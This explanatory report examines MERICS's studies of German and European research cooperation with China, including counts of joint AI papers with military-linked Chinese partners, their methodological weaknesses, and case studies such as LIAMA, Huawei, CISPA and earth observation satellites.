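# MERICS on German-Chinese Research Cooperation and Research Security

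## What MERICS is and why joint research with China became a security question

The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) is a think tank in Berlin that studies contemporary China and its relations with Europe. Stiftung Mercator, a private foundation, set it up in 2013 and remains its sole shareholder. One of its subjects is research security, which means protecting research from unwanted transfer of knowledge, foreign interference and harmful use of results. Six people contribute repeatedly to its work on how German and other European scientists cooperate with China. Antonia Hmaidi, who co-heads a programme there, works on semiconductors and the geopolitics of technology. Rebecca Arcesati follows AI regulation, Wendy Chang is a computer scientist who studies Chinese AI, and Altynay Junusova covers space and quantum technology. Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau has led the work on science and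 innovation policy. Claudia Wessling co-wrote, with Bernhard Bartsch, the *Executive Summary* (2026) of a comparison of how European countries deal with Chinese technology.

MERICS is also under Chinese sanctions. On 22 March 2021 the EU imposed sanctions over human rights abuses in Xinjiang, and Beijing responded the same day by sanctioning ten Europeans and four European institutions, including MERICS. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Announces Sanctions on Relevant EU Entities and Personnel* (2021), the Chinese Foreign Ministry accused all fourteen of harming China's sovereignty and spreading "lies and disinformation". It made no separate charge against MERICS and did not mention research cooperation. The ministry barred the ten individuals and their families from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, and restricted them and their associated institutions from doing business with China.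 MERICS rejected the allegations. In a *Statement by European Research Institute Directors*, published by the Berlin foreign-policy institute SWP, the heads of other institutes noted that Beijing had sanctioned academics as well as politicians, and described MERICS as the largest European think tank focused on China.

### Who pays for the studies

Stiftung Mercator was MERICS's only funder until 2018. It put €33 million into the institute in the first ten years, according to MERICS's *Getting China right*, and has committed another €12 million for 2024 to 2028. Public funding has grown since 2018. In 2024 the foundation supplied 52.6 percent of a budget of just under €4 million, according to MERICS's *Governance*. That year the German government decided to give the institute €500,000 annually for running costs. The Foreign Office, the Chancellery, several other ministries and the European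 Commission fund individual projects.

Governments sponsored most of the main studies on research with China. The German Foreign Office supported *AI Entanglements* (2023), by Arcesati, Chang and colleagues, which counts joint AI papers. The federal research ministry (BMBF until 2025, BMFTR since) is paying about €460,000 over three years for the China Tech Observatory, a running assessment of six Chinese technologies that MERICS launched in September 2024 (MERICS, 2024). The same ministry funds a project with the Institute for Security Policy at Kiel University on how China uses civilian technology to modernise its military. The US State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research supported one study, *Controlling the Innovation Chain* (2023), by Groenewegen-Lau and Laha, on how the Chinese state steers science. MERICS says that it gives priority to European funding, and this exception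 matters because the United States is China's main rival in the field under study.

MERICS has published principles to address doubts about its independence. It says it "retains sole editorial control over its ideas and products", refuses money that comes with an attempt to control findings, and gives clients and members no influence over its plans or results. However, Frank Hartmann, a division head at the Foreign Office, sits on the board that advises its management on strategy.

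MERICS assesses the policies of ministries that fund it, and has criticised them. *Europe's research dilemma* (2026), a comment by Junusova and Hmaidi that the research ministry paid for, puts Germany among the countries that "have done little" to turn EU recommendations on research security into national rules. That is decent evidence that the ministry does not edit the conclusions. Influence over which questions get asked is harder to rule out. When the observatory started, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, then research minister, said Germany should not be naive about China and welcomed the project as a way to assess the risks of cooperation. A ministry that already sees a danger is likely to commission work on it, whatever the researchers then find.

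### How civilian research can reach the military

Dual-use research has both civilian and military applications. In AI, the same method can serve both. For example, a robot that can find its way around a warehouse can also do so on a battlefield. Arcesati and colleagues give another example from computer vision, where one technique can help a hospital spot cancerous cells sooner and help a camera pick out the facial features of an ethnic group. MERICS considers this harmful use in policing alongside military use because of the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in China.

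Most technologies have some dual use, whichever country develops them. The particular worry about China comes from military-civil fusion, the policy of using civilian science and industry to modernise the armed forces, and military technology to advance civilian industry. Nouwens and Legarda (2018), in *Emerging technology dominance*, traced its growth under Xi Jinping. The government lowered the barriers that had kept private companies out of the defence industry, the Communist Party created a central commission in 2017 to coordinate the policy, and branches of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) signed agreements with universities and software companies. The US State Department, in *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?* (2020), described eliminating the barriers between civilian research and the military as a key part of the policy. China was still short of that aim in 2018, when Nouwens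 and Legarda found that state-owned companies dominated the defence sector and that it remained difficult to bring private firms together with them. Beijing has since dropped the phrase. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026) argues that it did so because the term had become an irritant in relations with the United States, and that the strategy itself continues.

A European university can first check where a Chinese partner works. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is the PLA's top institution for research and education, so anyone who writes a paper with a colleague there is working with the Chinese military. The Seven Sons of National Defence are harder to judge. They are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics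 and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. All seven are nominally civilian and answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, but they supply much of the defence sector's research and staff. They also do a lot of harmless work. Arcesati and colleagues found many papers on medical and environmental AI that Europeans had written with nominally civilian universities of this sort.

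The way China funds science partly explains how research results get from laboratories to the military. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha examined this funding programme by programme. The "innovation chain" in their title is the Chinese planners' term for the whole path from basic research to a finished product, and Beijing now wants to align every step with national goals. After a reform that began in 2015, the government merged several older funds, including the 973 programme for basic research, into the National Key R&D Programme. Between 2016 and 2021, the programme launched 5,262 projects in 96 fields, from quantum control to stem cells. Universities and research institutes receive most of the grants, and the programme draws no strict line between basic and applied work. In some calls, officials and companies formulate the problem and scientists compete to solve it.

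The laboratories have come under similar pressure. China has 533 "state key laboratories", a designation that brings steady annual funding as long as a laboratory passes a review every five years. Under a reorganisation due to run until 2025, they had to show how their work served national needs to keep central support. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha stress self-reliance as the motive. From 2018 Beijing could see that the United States was able to cut Chinese companies off from key technologies, and it began replacing what it imported. Their study is mostly about commerce and industrial policy and covers the army only marginally.

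It does appear, though, in a case from Shenyang. The State Key Laboratory of Robotics there is part of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a civilian body. In 2018 it won 24 million yuan from the civilian National Key R&D Programme to develop drones for the police. The team demonstrated a prototype to "user representatives" from the Ministry of Public Security and from the Academy of Military Sciences, which is a PLA institution. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha do not say whether the military academy adopted the design, and the grant was for police equipment from the start. One of the project's papers, from 2021, is about helping mobile robots in factories read radio tags quickly. A foreign engineer who came across it would have had little reason to think of drones, police or soldiers.

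The account mentions no European participants in that project. The older examples in Nouwens and Legarda show European involvement more clearly. China joined the EU's Galileo satellite navigation programme as a partner in 2003 and contributed €200 million. The EU excluded it in 2007, but by then Chinese engineers had gained access to information about the system, some of it dual-use, and reportedly built it into China's own Beidou network. The second example is the quantum satellite that China launched in 2016. The Austrian physicist Anton Zeilinger first took the idea to the European Space Agency, which came to no decision. He then turned to a Chinese team under Pan Jianwei, whose doctorate he had supervised. The satellite may help Beijing build a communications network that is very hard to tap. Nobody stole anything in this case, and a better-run European agency might have kept the project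 in Europe.

Ahlers and Heberer point out in *More Exchange At Eye-Level* (2021) that the Chinese state's demands on scientists are not new, since Chinese governments, including the ruling party of the 1930s, expected research to serve the nation well before the Communists took power. They also warn against treating every Chinese scholar as an arm of the Communist Party. The historical point is fair, but it does not apply to the funding reforms, which are recent and change what a Chinese partner has to deliver.

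### The German rules before 2024

Just after the sanctions of 2021, Ahlers and Heberer wrote that scientific cooperation had until recently seemed "largely untouched by political disputes". A year later, Russia's attack on Ukraine led Germans to reconsider their dependence on authoritarian states. The broadcaster DW and its partners then investigated papers that European researchers had written with colleagues at Chinese military universities, and found at least 349 with German participation.

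Almost none of this broke any rule. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees the freedom of science, research and teaching, and universities decide for themselves whom they work with. CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava that maps academic ties with China, reported in *Germany* (2022) that as of June that year it had found no German law specifically regulating cooperation with Chinese or other authoritarian partners.

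Export control was the main legal check. The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) can examine a research project for security risks and in certain cases stop it. But researchers had to approach BAFA themselves, so the office depended on them to recognise that their work was sensitive. Basic research also usually needed no approval, even when it had possible military uses. EU export rules define basic research roughly as work that mainly seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles and has no specific practical aim.

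The exemption covers a great deal of science that no one would want an export office to license, but it rests on a distinction between basic and applied research that the Chinese reforms have blurred. A joint paper can count as basic research in Stuttgart while the Chinese partners' grant comes from a programme meant to lead to products. Scientists also do not always stay within the exemption. An export control officer at a European university told Arcesati and colleagues that scientists there routinely did "clearly dual-use" AI research with military-linked partners in China, and that most of it was not basic. The national authority had recently ordered the officer to halt one such project even though the software involved was on no control list, which suggests that an authority could act on unlisted technology when it knew about a case.

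Universities had guidelines for everything below that threshold. In 2020 the German Rectors' Conference, the association of university heads, published guiding questions on cooperation with China, which universities could use voluntarily. The questions called for more transparency. CEIAS tested this by asking 55 universities and research institutes about their links with Chinese institutions, and three gave substantial answers. Some federal states had no freedom of information law, and some others had laws that exempted research institutions.

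From what it could gather, CEIAS listed 784 links between the 55 universities and Chinese partners, 217 of them with institutions that an Australian tracker of defence universities rates as high or very high risk. These figures need some care because CEIAS deliberately included universities already known for Chinese ties and often did not know what the cooperation was about. Only eight of the 217 links brought the German side any money, so it is hard to argue that universities were selling access. It is more likely that their researchers were working with people they knew and had not been asked to check who employed them. Such links still tend to come to light through the press. In December, for example, Eckert (2026), in *Professor der Bundeswehr-Uni forscht mit militärnahen Einrichtungen in China*, reported on a professor at a German armed forces university whose company had enabled research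 on motors that could be used in drones.

### The studies in order

MERICS came to the subject from defence policy and moved towards the universities over several years.

- 2018: with the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, Nouwens and Legarda survey China's progress in dual-use technologies.
- 2020: a report with Rhodium Group, a New York research firm, looks at research collaborations alongside Chinese investment in Europe.
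- 2021: policy papers take up how the EU should handle research ties with China.
- 2023: Groenewegen-Lau and Laha describe the state's grip on Chinese science in February, and Arcesati and colleagues count joint AI papers in November.
- 2025: Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter, in *The Trade-offs of Innovating in China in Times of Global Technology Rivalry*, turn to European companies that do research there.
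- 2026: the Kiel project takes up earth observation satellites, MERICS's *Fragmented Europe* compares 24 countries, and a guide announced in ChinaFile's *Secure Research on and in China* (2026) deals with the safety of scholars who study China.

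## Counting joint AI papers

For *AI Entanglements*, Arcesati and colleagues found 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with at least one author at an institution in China and at least one in Europe. They then counted how many had a Chinese partner with military ties, and picked out examples that combined a risky partner with a sensitive topic such as surveillance or missile guidance.

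### Building the dataset

The data come from OpenAlex, an open database of scientific papers that records authors, their institutions and, where available, their funders. Europe here means the EU, the UK, Norway and Switzerland, and China includes Hong Kong. Arcesati and colleagues took these steps:

1. They drew up a list of AI keywords, adapting earlier lists from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and searched the full text of papers for each one.
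2. To remove false hits, they kept only papers that OpenAlex itself had tagged "Artificial Intelligence".
3. They placed each author in a country by institution. For company laboratories they used the headquarters of the parent company.
4. They dropped papers with more than 20 authors, because OpenAlex identifies institutions poorly on very long author lists and such papers are weak evidence of a link between any two of them.
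5. They counted a paper once for each pair of institutions on it, however many authors each institution had.

As a check, Arcesati and colleagues compared OpenAlex with Scopus, another large database, for papers by Swedish and Chinese authors. The totals were usually within 5 percent of each other, which suggests that OpenAlex is not missing many papers. But the comparison does not test whether the papers are about AI, and the search criteria look broad. The keywords include "computer vision" and "target tracking", but also "algorithm" and "parameter", which appear in most technical writing, so the selection must depend heavily on OpenAlex's own tags. Those tags are imprecise. The most common subject tag reported for the AI papers is quantum mechanics, with 10,329 papers, ahead of machine learning with 9,278. It is hard to believe that more than a quarter of this research concerns quantum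 mechanics. Some of the 36,951 papers are probably ordinary engineering with a little machine learning in it.

Under the headquarters rule, Huawei's staff in Germany count as Chinese and Siemens's staff in China as German. A paper by Huawei researchers in Germany and a German university therefore counts as joint research with China, even if none of its authors lives in China. Companies appear on 8,457 of the papers, more than a fifth, and Huawei alone wrote 534 with European partners.

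The count misses some cooperation. Arcesati and colleagues left out patents, and they warn that scientific papers under-represent corporate research and hardware such as chips and robots. They also looked at CNKI, China's largest database of scientific literature, but found very few AI papers there with European or American partners.

### Who works with China

British institutions took part in 17,266 of the joint papers, about 47 percent. Germany came second with 4,472, or 12 percent, followed by France with 2,971. These national figures overlap, since a paper can have authors in several European countries.

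Europe and China published more than twice as many joint AI papers in 2021 as in 2017. Over those years, joint papers grew from around 5 to around 10 percent of Europe's AI output, but only from 6 to 8 percent of China's English-language AI output, because China's own research was expanding faster. The share of all Chinese AI papers would be much smaller, because roughly 80 percent of them appeared only in Chinese-language journals in 2020.

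The gap is widest for Britain. Joint papers with China rose from 11 to 21 percent of British AI research in four years, while papers with British partners made up about 3 percent of China's English-language output. Arcesati and colleagues suspect a growing dependency. Part of the gap exists because the same papers make up a larger share of Britain's smaller total, but that does not explain why the British share nearly doubled.

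In Germany, cooperation is concentrated at a few institutions. The Technical University of Munich (TU Munich) has 1,348 joint papers, more than twice as many as second-placed RWTH Aachen, and is involved in seven of the ten strongest links between a German and a Chinese institution. Of the 527 German institutions with any joint papers, 370 have fewer than ten. TU Munich contributed to about 30 percent of the German total if the 1,348 are all separate papers, but some may be counted more than once because a paper with two Chinese universities forms two links.

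Most joint papers came from individuals who knew each other rather than from formal partnerships between universities. Many authors at European institutions are probably Chinese nationals studying or doing research there. Arcesati told Science|Business, in *Europe still working with China on military and surveillance uses* (2023), that many of them seemed to be writing with colleagues back in China. OpenAlex records where authors work but not where they come from, so nobody can check this with the data. These personal ties matter for policy because a rule about agreements between universities would miss a doctoral student who writes a paper with a former supervisor.

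Europe also gains from the collaboration. Papers with Chinese co-authors have been cited more often than European papers in general, and China leads in computer vision, one of the most common shared topics.

### Who pays

Roughly half of the joint papers name a funder, and Arcesati and colleagues state that 80 percent of these had Chinese funding. About 40 percent of all joint papers therefore acknowledge Chinese funding. The share that received it could be as high as 90 percent if every paper without a named funder also had Chinese support.

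Even the 40 percent is uncertain. The 80 percent closely matches the share of funding acknowledgements in the study that name Chinese funders (37,877 of 47,745, or 79.3 percent). That is a share of acknowledgements, not papers, and many papers acknowledge more than one grant. A paper with four Chinese grants and one German grant counts as four Chinese acknowledgements and one European one.

Chinese government programmes account for 60 percent of the disclosed funding, and universities for most of the rest. The National Key R&D Programme, whose grants Beijing ties to national goals, appears as a funder on 1,823 papers, about 5 percent of the total. Seven papers list funding from a programme for basic defence research.

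The concern is that funders set the research agenda. Arcesati told Science|Business that the research seemed to follow Chinese initiative more than European, which could influence priorities. One explanation for part of the imbalance is that the papers tend to have many more authors in China than in Europe, and more authors bring more grants to acknowledge. Even in EU-funded projects, the Chinese government has paid for the Chinese partners since 2015, so a Chinese grant on a joint paper may only mean that each side paid for its own researchers.

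### Partners with military links

Of the 36,951 papers, 16,386 had a co-author at a military-linked institution. Arcesati and colleagues call this roughly half, but it is 44 percent.

The figure depends heavily on what counts as a link. The researchers based their list of risky institutions on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's defence universities tracker and their own research. The list includes 17 bodies under the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, among them NUDT. It also includes the Seven Sons universities, five others with a similar role in the arms industry, and 11 state-owned defence companies. Another 20 universities are included because the state agency for the defence industry supervises them. These include Peking University and Zhejiang University, two of China's best-known general universities.

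Papers with the Seven Sons total 10,051. Papers with bodies under direct military control total just under 1,800, including 1,081 with NUDT. Both totals are a little too high because some papers involve two such partners. Only about 11 percent of the 16,386 papers, and under 5 percent of all joint papers, were therefore written with the military itself. Most of the 16,386 papers involve the Seven Sons, which also do civilian research.

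The rows of the breakdown also add up to only 13,974, which leaves at least 2,412 papers in the total with partners that Arcesati and colleagues do not itemise. Some of these may be with general universities such as Peking or Zhejiang, which are on the list of risky institutions but not in the breakdown. The count would have been higher if Arcesati and colleagues had not chosen to leave out Tsinghua University, which does important military AI research and trains PLA students in computer science.

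Identifying laboratories would give a finer measure, but OpenAlex usually lists only the university. Arcesati and colleagues give the example of Shenzhen University, which appears on 581 of the joint papers and hosts a national laboratory for automated target recognition. They do not know whether any of the co-authors worked in that laboratory.

For these reasons nobody can say how many of the 16,386 papers were risky. Arcesati told Science|Business that a significant proportion were on medical AI, but gave no number. A joint paper does not show that the Chinese side learned something new, since the knowledge may have flowed towards Europe, and it is even weaker evidence that the PLA used the result. PLA engineers can read any published paper, whether or not a European helped to write it. Cooperation can add know-how that people pick up while working together, which a database of publications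 does not record.

### Crossing partners with topics

To get closer to the real risk, Arcesati and colleagues made separate keyword lists for four sensitive uses of AI. They searched for papers that matched the keywords and also had a co-author at a Chinese institution with a record in that area. Each search turned up papers with German authors:

| Use | Sample keywords | Chinese partners | A German example |
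|---|---|---|---|
| Public security and biometric surveillance | biometrics, emotion recognition | police bodies and civilian institutions close to them | University of Augsburg, recognising emotion in speech (2021) |
| Cybersecurity | automated anomaly detection, automated exploit | leading cybersecurity schools and institutions with links to hacking groups | Technical University of Berlin with NUDT, detecting anomalies (2022) |
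| Information operations | deepfake, face generation | military-linked institutions | Max Planck Institute for Informatics with Shandong University, classifying fake news (2018) |
| Other military uses | target tracking, UAV (drone) | military-linked institutions | TU Munich with Beijing Institute of Technology, controlling the time and angle of an impact (2019) |

The study lists 34 such papers as examples but does not give the total number the searches found. The examples vary widely. Cranfield University's 2017 paper with Beijing Institute of Technology has "missile guidance" in its title, and a civilian reading is hard to think of. A paper by Leiden University and NUDT, listed under information operations, is about transferring fashion styles between pictures of people. Related techniques can produce fake images, but the connection is distant.

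Titles can also make research sound more alarming than it is. One of the surveillance papers reviews a challenge in "cross-ethnicity face anti-spoofing", and Science|Business described the joint research as including automatic ethnicity recognition. Anti-spoofing means telling a live face from a photograph or mask held up to the camera, and a cross-ethnicity version tests whether this works equally well for different ethnic groups. Such a system does not sort people by ethnicity, though Chinese police could make use of better face recognition.

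In the best-known German case, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces, published a paper in 2022 with colleagues at the PLA Information Engineering University. The paper deals with extracting buildings from satellite or aerial images, and specifically with transferring a model from one area to another so that it can recognise buildings in places it was not trained on. Arcesati and colleagues point out that extracting data from such images is a prerequisite for automated targeting. It is also useful for making maps and finding damaged houses after an earthquake, so the topic alone would not settle whether the research was military. The Chinese university's affiliation is stronger evidence, because it answered to the part of the PLA responsible for cyber, electronic and psychological warfare. Its link to the army is clear from its name, without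 a keyword search or a database.

### Why other counts give other totals

Two earlier counts were far smaller. The first came from the China Science Investigation of May 2022, in which DW and its partners found the 349 German papers. The Dutch outlet Follow the Money and the German newsroom CORRECTIV led the investigation. Thirty journalists searched more than 350,000 scientific papers from 2000 to early 2022 and found 2,994 with a European author and a partner at a Chinese military university. NL Times, in *European universities partnered with Chinese military on 3,000 studies in two decades* (2022), put the British share at 1,389 papers and the Dutch share at 288, and reported that 2,210 of the papers involved NUDT. The count also included the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which works on nuclear weapons, according to Delta, the news site of Delft University of Technology.

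For DW's *Are European academics helping China's military?* (2022), the journalists also asked independent researchers to read some of the German papers. One paper, on tracking groups of people, had an obvious use in surveillance. Another was about estimating the depth of objects in images. An expert thought it could help an adversary interpret poor images but could also help outsiders confirm a repressive government's hidden sites, and could not say which use mattered more. Two universities replied that their papers were basic research. DW also cautions that several papers may come from the same project, so the 2,994 papers may represent fewer collaborations.

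The Center for Research Security & Integrity (CRSI), an American non-profit, made the second count, which focused on Germany. Its founder, Jeffrey Stoff, worked for US federal agencies for two decades and wants firm limits on cooperation with China. The study appeared in January 2023 and covers science and engineering, according to *Out of bounds?*, Universität Hamburg's announcement of a panel discussion with Stoff. Research Professional News reported that CRSI identified 835 articles that German authors had written with institutions linked to the PLA and other military institutes between 2016 and May 2022. Stoff had screened about 43,000 papers, according to Newsweek's *How U.S. Scientists are Collaborating with China's Military*, so the 835 are about 2 percent. The China Academy of Engineering Physics accounts for 283 of the 835.

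| Count | Years | Fields | Chinese partners counted | European papers | German papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcesati and colleagues | 2017–2022 | AI | military bodies, Seven Sons and others with close ties | 16,386 | about 1,765* |
| China Science Investigation | 2000–early 2022 | all sciences | military universities and institutes | 2,994 | 349 |
| CRSI | 2016–May 2022 | science and engineering | PLA and other military institutes | – | 835 |

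*Sum of the partners in the breakdown, with some papers counted twice.

Arcesati and colleagues counted more than five times as many papers as the journalists did, even though they covered one field over six years and the journalists covered all of science over two decades. The main reason is that the two groups defined a military link differently. CRSI treated work with the Seven Sons and state defence companies as a problem in addition to the 835 papers, whereas Arcesati and colleagues included it in their main figure. By their definition, about 39 percent of Germany's joint AI papers had a military-linked partner.

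The totals are much closer when both counts cover the same partner. For NUDT alone, the journalists found 2,210 European papers across all fields since 2000, and Arcesati and colleagues found 1,081 in AI since 2017. The German figures are at least 230 and 138. These numbers are reasonably consistent if much of the joint work with NUDT is recent and related to AI.

It is less clear why CRSI found more than twice as many German papers as the journalists did, over a much shorter period. One reason is probably that some laboratories' English names leave out defence links that their Chinese names mention. Newsweek gives the example of a laboratory in Chengdu whose English name mentions only "communications", while a Chinese version refers to national defence and to protecting tactical communications from interference. Stoff's team looked for such differences, which a search by English name would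 miss.

CRSI has since counted papers by laboratory instead of by university. In *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (2026), Stoff, Sava and Eads traced 45 laboratories that the Chinese government designates as defence laboratories. These laboratories appear on 52,703 articles from January 2019 to July 2025, with or without foreign authors, and nearly 1,800 of these articles have American co-authors. Several of the laboratories belong to general universities, including Peking University. A rule based on the university would therefore either catch thousands of harmless papers or miss the laboratory. Stoff and colleagues favour a strict line but accept that co-authorship figures offer "little insight into the nature of the research engagements".

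Their study concentrates on the United States and covers all fields, so it does not extend the European AI figures beyond 2022. Those figures were incomplete even for 2022, because OpenAlex was still adding papers when Arcesati and colleagues collected the data in May 2023. They are best read as a record of the years up to 2021, when cooperation was growing quickly. That growth may not have continued. Global Neighbours' *China–Global Research Collaboration at Stake* (2025) reports a recent decline in the papers that Chinese scientists publish with foreign colleagues.

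## What case studies, interviews and surveys show

MERICS has used individual cases, interviews and surveys to study what each side gains from joint research and how risky projects come about, because counts of joint papers show who works with whom but reveal little about either question.

An early example is *Chinese FDI in Europe*, a 2020 report by MERICS and Rhodium Group. It mainly covered Chinese investment in the EU, which had fallen by a third, from €18 billion in 2018 to €12 billion in 2019. Because buying a firm is only one way to acquire technology, the report also had a special chapter on research collaborations at companies and universities. MERICS and Rhodium Group based their approach to separating harmless projects from worrying ones on investment screening, in which a government reviews particular deals for particular dangers and lets the rest go ahead. In MERICS's press release,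 *Chinese foreign direct investment in the EU 2019*, they called for similar scrutiny of research. They warned that if Europe did nothing, its allies would push back, which could lead to a costly and unnecessary decoupling from China. Because this warning is about how allies would react, it would hold even if no European research had ever reached the PLA.

Research collaboration is only partly comparable to investment, because it is harder for an authority to know when to review it. A takeover has a buyer, a price and a closing date, while a collaboration may start with an email between two people who met at a conference.

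### LIAMA, Siemens and Huawei

For *AI Entanglements*, Arcesati and colleagues counted papers and also studied several laboratories. The oldest is the Sino-European Laboratory of Informatics, Automation and Applied Mathematics (LIAMA). The French computing institute Inria and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 1997 to help China develop AI research and to encourage Chinese scientists to publish abroad. At its peak it connected 18 laboratories in China and France. Airbus, Tsinghua University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, joined later.

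LIAMA is a fairly clear case of knowledge moving to China, because the Chinese institute credits the laboratory for the institute's Brainnetome project. Arcesati and colleagues rank this brain atlas among China's most advanced work combining AI and neuroscience. Some of the credit may be politeness towards a partner, but the laboratory's purpose was to help Chinese science, and it seems to have done so.

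The Chinese institute's police work is a concern. Its National Laboratory of Pattern Recognition hosted LIAMA, and the joint projects included biometric recognition. The institute works extensively with the police, and some of those partnerships have led to commercial systems for recognising faces, irises and palm prints, including for use in Xinjiang. Arcesati and colleagues do not trace any of these systems to LIAMA, but they say joint biometrics projects with this institute would be unlikely to get official approval today. LIAMA may no longer be active. Its website was down when they wrote, and they date its last reported activities to 2019, although one of their notes mentions a lecture series on biometrics in 2021.

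Siemens went to China to learn and to sell, and in 2019 it chose Beijing for its first AI laboratory outside Germany. It was attracted by the supply of AI specialists, competitive local industries and the chance to experiment quickly. The laboratory works mainly on industrial AI and automation. Siemens now has to check its research partners more carefully, and US export controls make it hard to buy powerful chips for training AI. Most of this account comes from an interview with one company representative, who had reason to view the laboratory favourably.

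Huawei has brought its laboratories to Europe. In 2019 it announced that it would spend €100 million over five years on its European AI programme. Its main AI laboratory, Noah's Ark, has branches in Paris and London that work on vision, language and AI theory, and a laboratory in Zurich develops new computing and storage systems. Arcesati and colleagues describe most of this work as fundamental research, except in Dublin, where Huawei applies computer vision to biometric surveillance. Several of the 534 papers that Huawei wrote with European partners also have co-authors at Chinese defence universities, and some of the results, such as facial recognition, would be useful for mass surveillance.

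Arcesati and colleagues also accuse Huawei of "poaching talent", a loaded term for hiring. The French mathematician Laurent Lafforgue, who joined the company in 2021, was free to choose his employer. The results that Huawei keeps to itself are a stronger concern. Joint papers cannot show much about those results, so the 534 papers may be the least worrying part of Huawei's work in Europe. In the Netherlands, Huawei's €3.5 million for a university laboratory working on multilingual search engines started a national debate. Arcesati and colleagues think the debate made Dutch politicians and universities more willing to act on research security.

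### What the interviewees reported

Arcesati and colleagues identify their interviewees only by role, such as "European computer scientist" or the leadership of a technical university in Northern Europe. Two of the interviews were about collaborations that, according to Arcesati and colleagues, fell through because the scientists listened to security advice. In one case, the Chinese company iFLYTEK, which has developed monitoring tools for the police, approached a European speech recognition researcher. In the other, a mathematician whose algorithms improve target recognition was about to invite a Chinese researcher who works on killer drones.

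An expert on Danish research security supplied the iFLYTEK case and an export control officer at a European university supplied the other, so neither story comes from the scientist involved. Such people are well placed to know when a scientist took advice, but they may remember the successes best. Two successes cannot show how often scientists ignored advice or never asked for it.

The same officer probably also spoke of "clearly dual-use" research with military-linked partners, since Arcesati and colleagues describe both sources in identical words. If so, much of the paper's most striking testimony comes from one person at one university.

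The officer's account is still valuable because, if reliable, it refutes the idea that the export exemption for basic research covers everything universities do with China. It doesn't show how many universities do similar work. Anonymity also makes the account harder to check, since outsiders can't ask the scientists whether they would call their work dual-use. But the officer might not have talked at all without anonymity, because speaking openly would have exposed colleagues.

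Case studies have a similar limit because researchers choose cases that interest them, usually because of the danger involved. In 2021, for example, a University of Huddersfield researcher co-wrote a study with colleagues at a university in Xi'an that runs joint laboratories with China's Ministry of Public Security. The study was about detecting "abnormalities" of behaviour in surveillance video. The case illustrates why a university should look at the partner and the topic together, but it can't be used to judge what most joint research looks like.

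### Two German cases from 2026

Two recent German cases, which come from outside MERICS, show how hard it is to get from a suspicious link to a proven leak.

In June the newspaper Handelsblatt alleged that CISPA, an information security research centre in Saarbrücken, had worked with Chinese scientists linked to military circles and with universities that may be on US sanctions lists, according to osna.fm's *German Research Ministry Demands Investigation into Cispa’s Alleged Ties to China*. On 22 June CISPA's shareholders ordered an external audit and provisionally relieved its founding director, Michael Backes, of his operational duties, according to a Bundestag paper. A forensic team from the accounting firm KPMG was to carry out the audit. The government told parliament that the audit would examine to what extent information had flowed to China, according to the Bundestag's *Sonderprüfung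 zu Vorgängen am CISPA Helmholtz-Zentrum* (2026).

According to Henschel, Soldato and Dreyer (2026), in *CISPA entfacht Debatte über Forschungssicherheit*, the auditors found that sensitive knowledge could have leaked at any time, but they could not confirm that any had. They also found failings in research security and management. Backes, who has since left, replied that exchanging information is the main purpose of scientific cooperation and not an offence. The report remains confidential, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Prüfer* (2026), so outsiders cannot judge the audit for themselves. Ronzheimer (2026), in *Maulkorb für Forschungspolitiker*, describes opposition complaints that nothing emerged from the research committee's discussion of the report. A think tank working from publications and interviews has little chance of settling whether knowledge leaked if a forensic audit cannot.

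The December case involves a professor of electric drives at the Bundeswehr University Munich. Ralph Weber and Filip Jirouš of the University of Basel say that he helped found a Chinese-German research centre, and Eckert reports that the professor's company partnered with the state-controlled China Northern Rare Earth. That company advertises its contribution to modernising China's defences. According to media reports, the centre helped develop motors that could be used in drones. The professor confirmed his involvement in general terms. He had not cleared it with the university and said he had no reason to, because his company was entirely separate. The university said it had not known of his involvement and also called his company independent, but its website describes the company as a spin-off and lists the company's employees as part of the professor's chair.

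The professor's involvement is established, but military use of the motors is only a possibility. The case also shows a gap in the data, because cooperation through a professor's private company may not produce a joint paper or an agreement with the university. An office that checks only those would miss it.

### Earth observation satellites

MERICS also examines satellites, a technology whose civilian and military uses are very hard to separate. Climate researchers use Earth observation satellites to find places with high emissions, track changes in remote permafrost and wetlands, and compare trends across the world. Some satellites carry hyperspectral cameras, which split light into many narrow bands so that software can tell one material from another. This helps to estimate how well a crop is growing.

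An army can use the same images to see whether a bridge is intact or where ships and vehicles are moving. Junusova and Hmaidi point out that Russia and Ukraine both use earth observation satellites to help with precision strikes. They name several Chinese programmes whose images have both civilian and military uses, including the Gaofen satellites, the Yunhai weather satellites and the Tianhui mapping satellites. They also see "clear evidence" that the PLA uses data from civilian satellites. Their main example is the Yaogan series, which Beijing calls civilian but which also does military reconnaissance. They add that Chinese companies reportedly sold images of Ukraine and Africa to Russia. Those sales would be serious, but they are weaker evidence about the PLA because the buyer was a foreign power.

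European scientists have trouble judging partners in this field. China's space sector is becoming more secretive, and Junusova and Hmaidi say that more and more Chinese institutions are concealing their military affiliations and that most Chinese research organisations now have ties to the military or the security services. If that is true, checking a partner's name would flag almost every institution and help little, which is why they want checks on individual projects. They give no figure for "most", and any figure would depend on what counts as a tie, as it does for the joint AI papers.

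The EU launched BioClima in 2025 under one of two "flagship initiatives" with China on global problems such as climate change and biodiversity loss. The Chinese state pays for the Chinese participants. China emits more carbon dioxide than any other country, and the United States is withdrawing from climate research, so Europe would have few substitutes for China as a partner if such cooperation ended. Junusova and Hmaidi cite BioClima as an example of cooperation that the EU is proud of but that faces growing scrutiny. They do not claim that it has helped the PLA.

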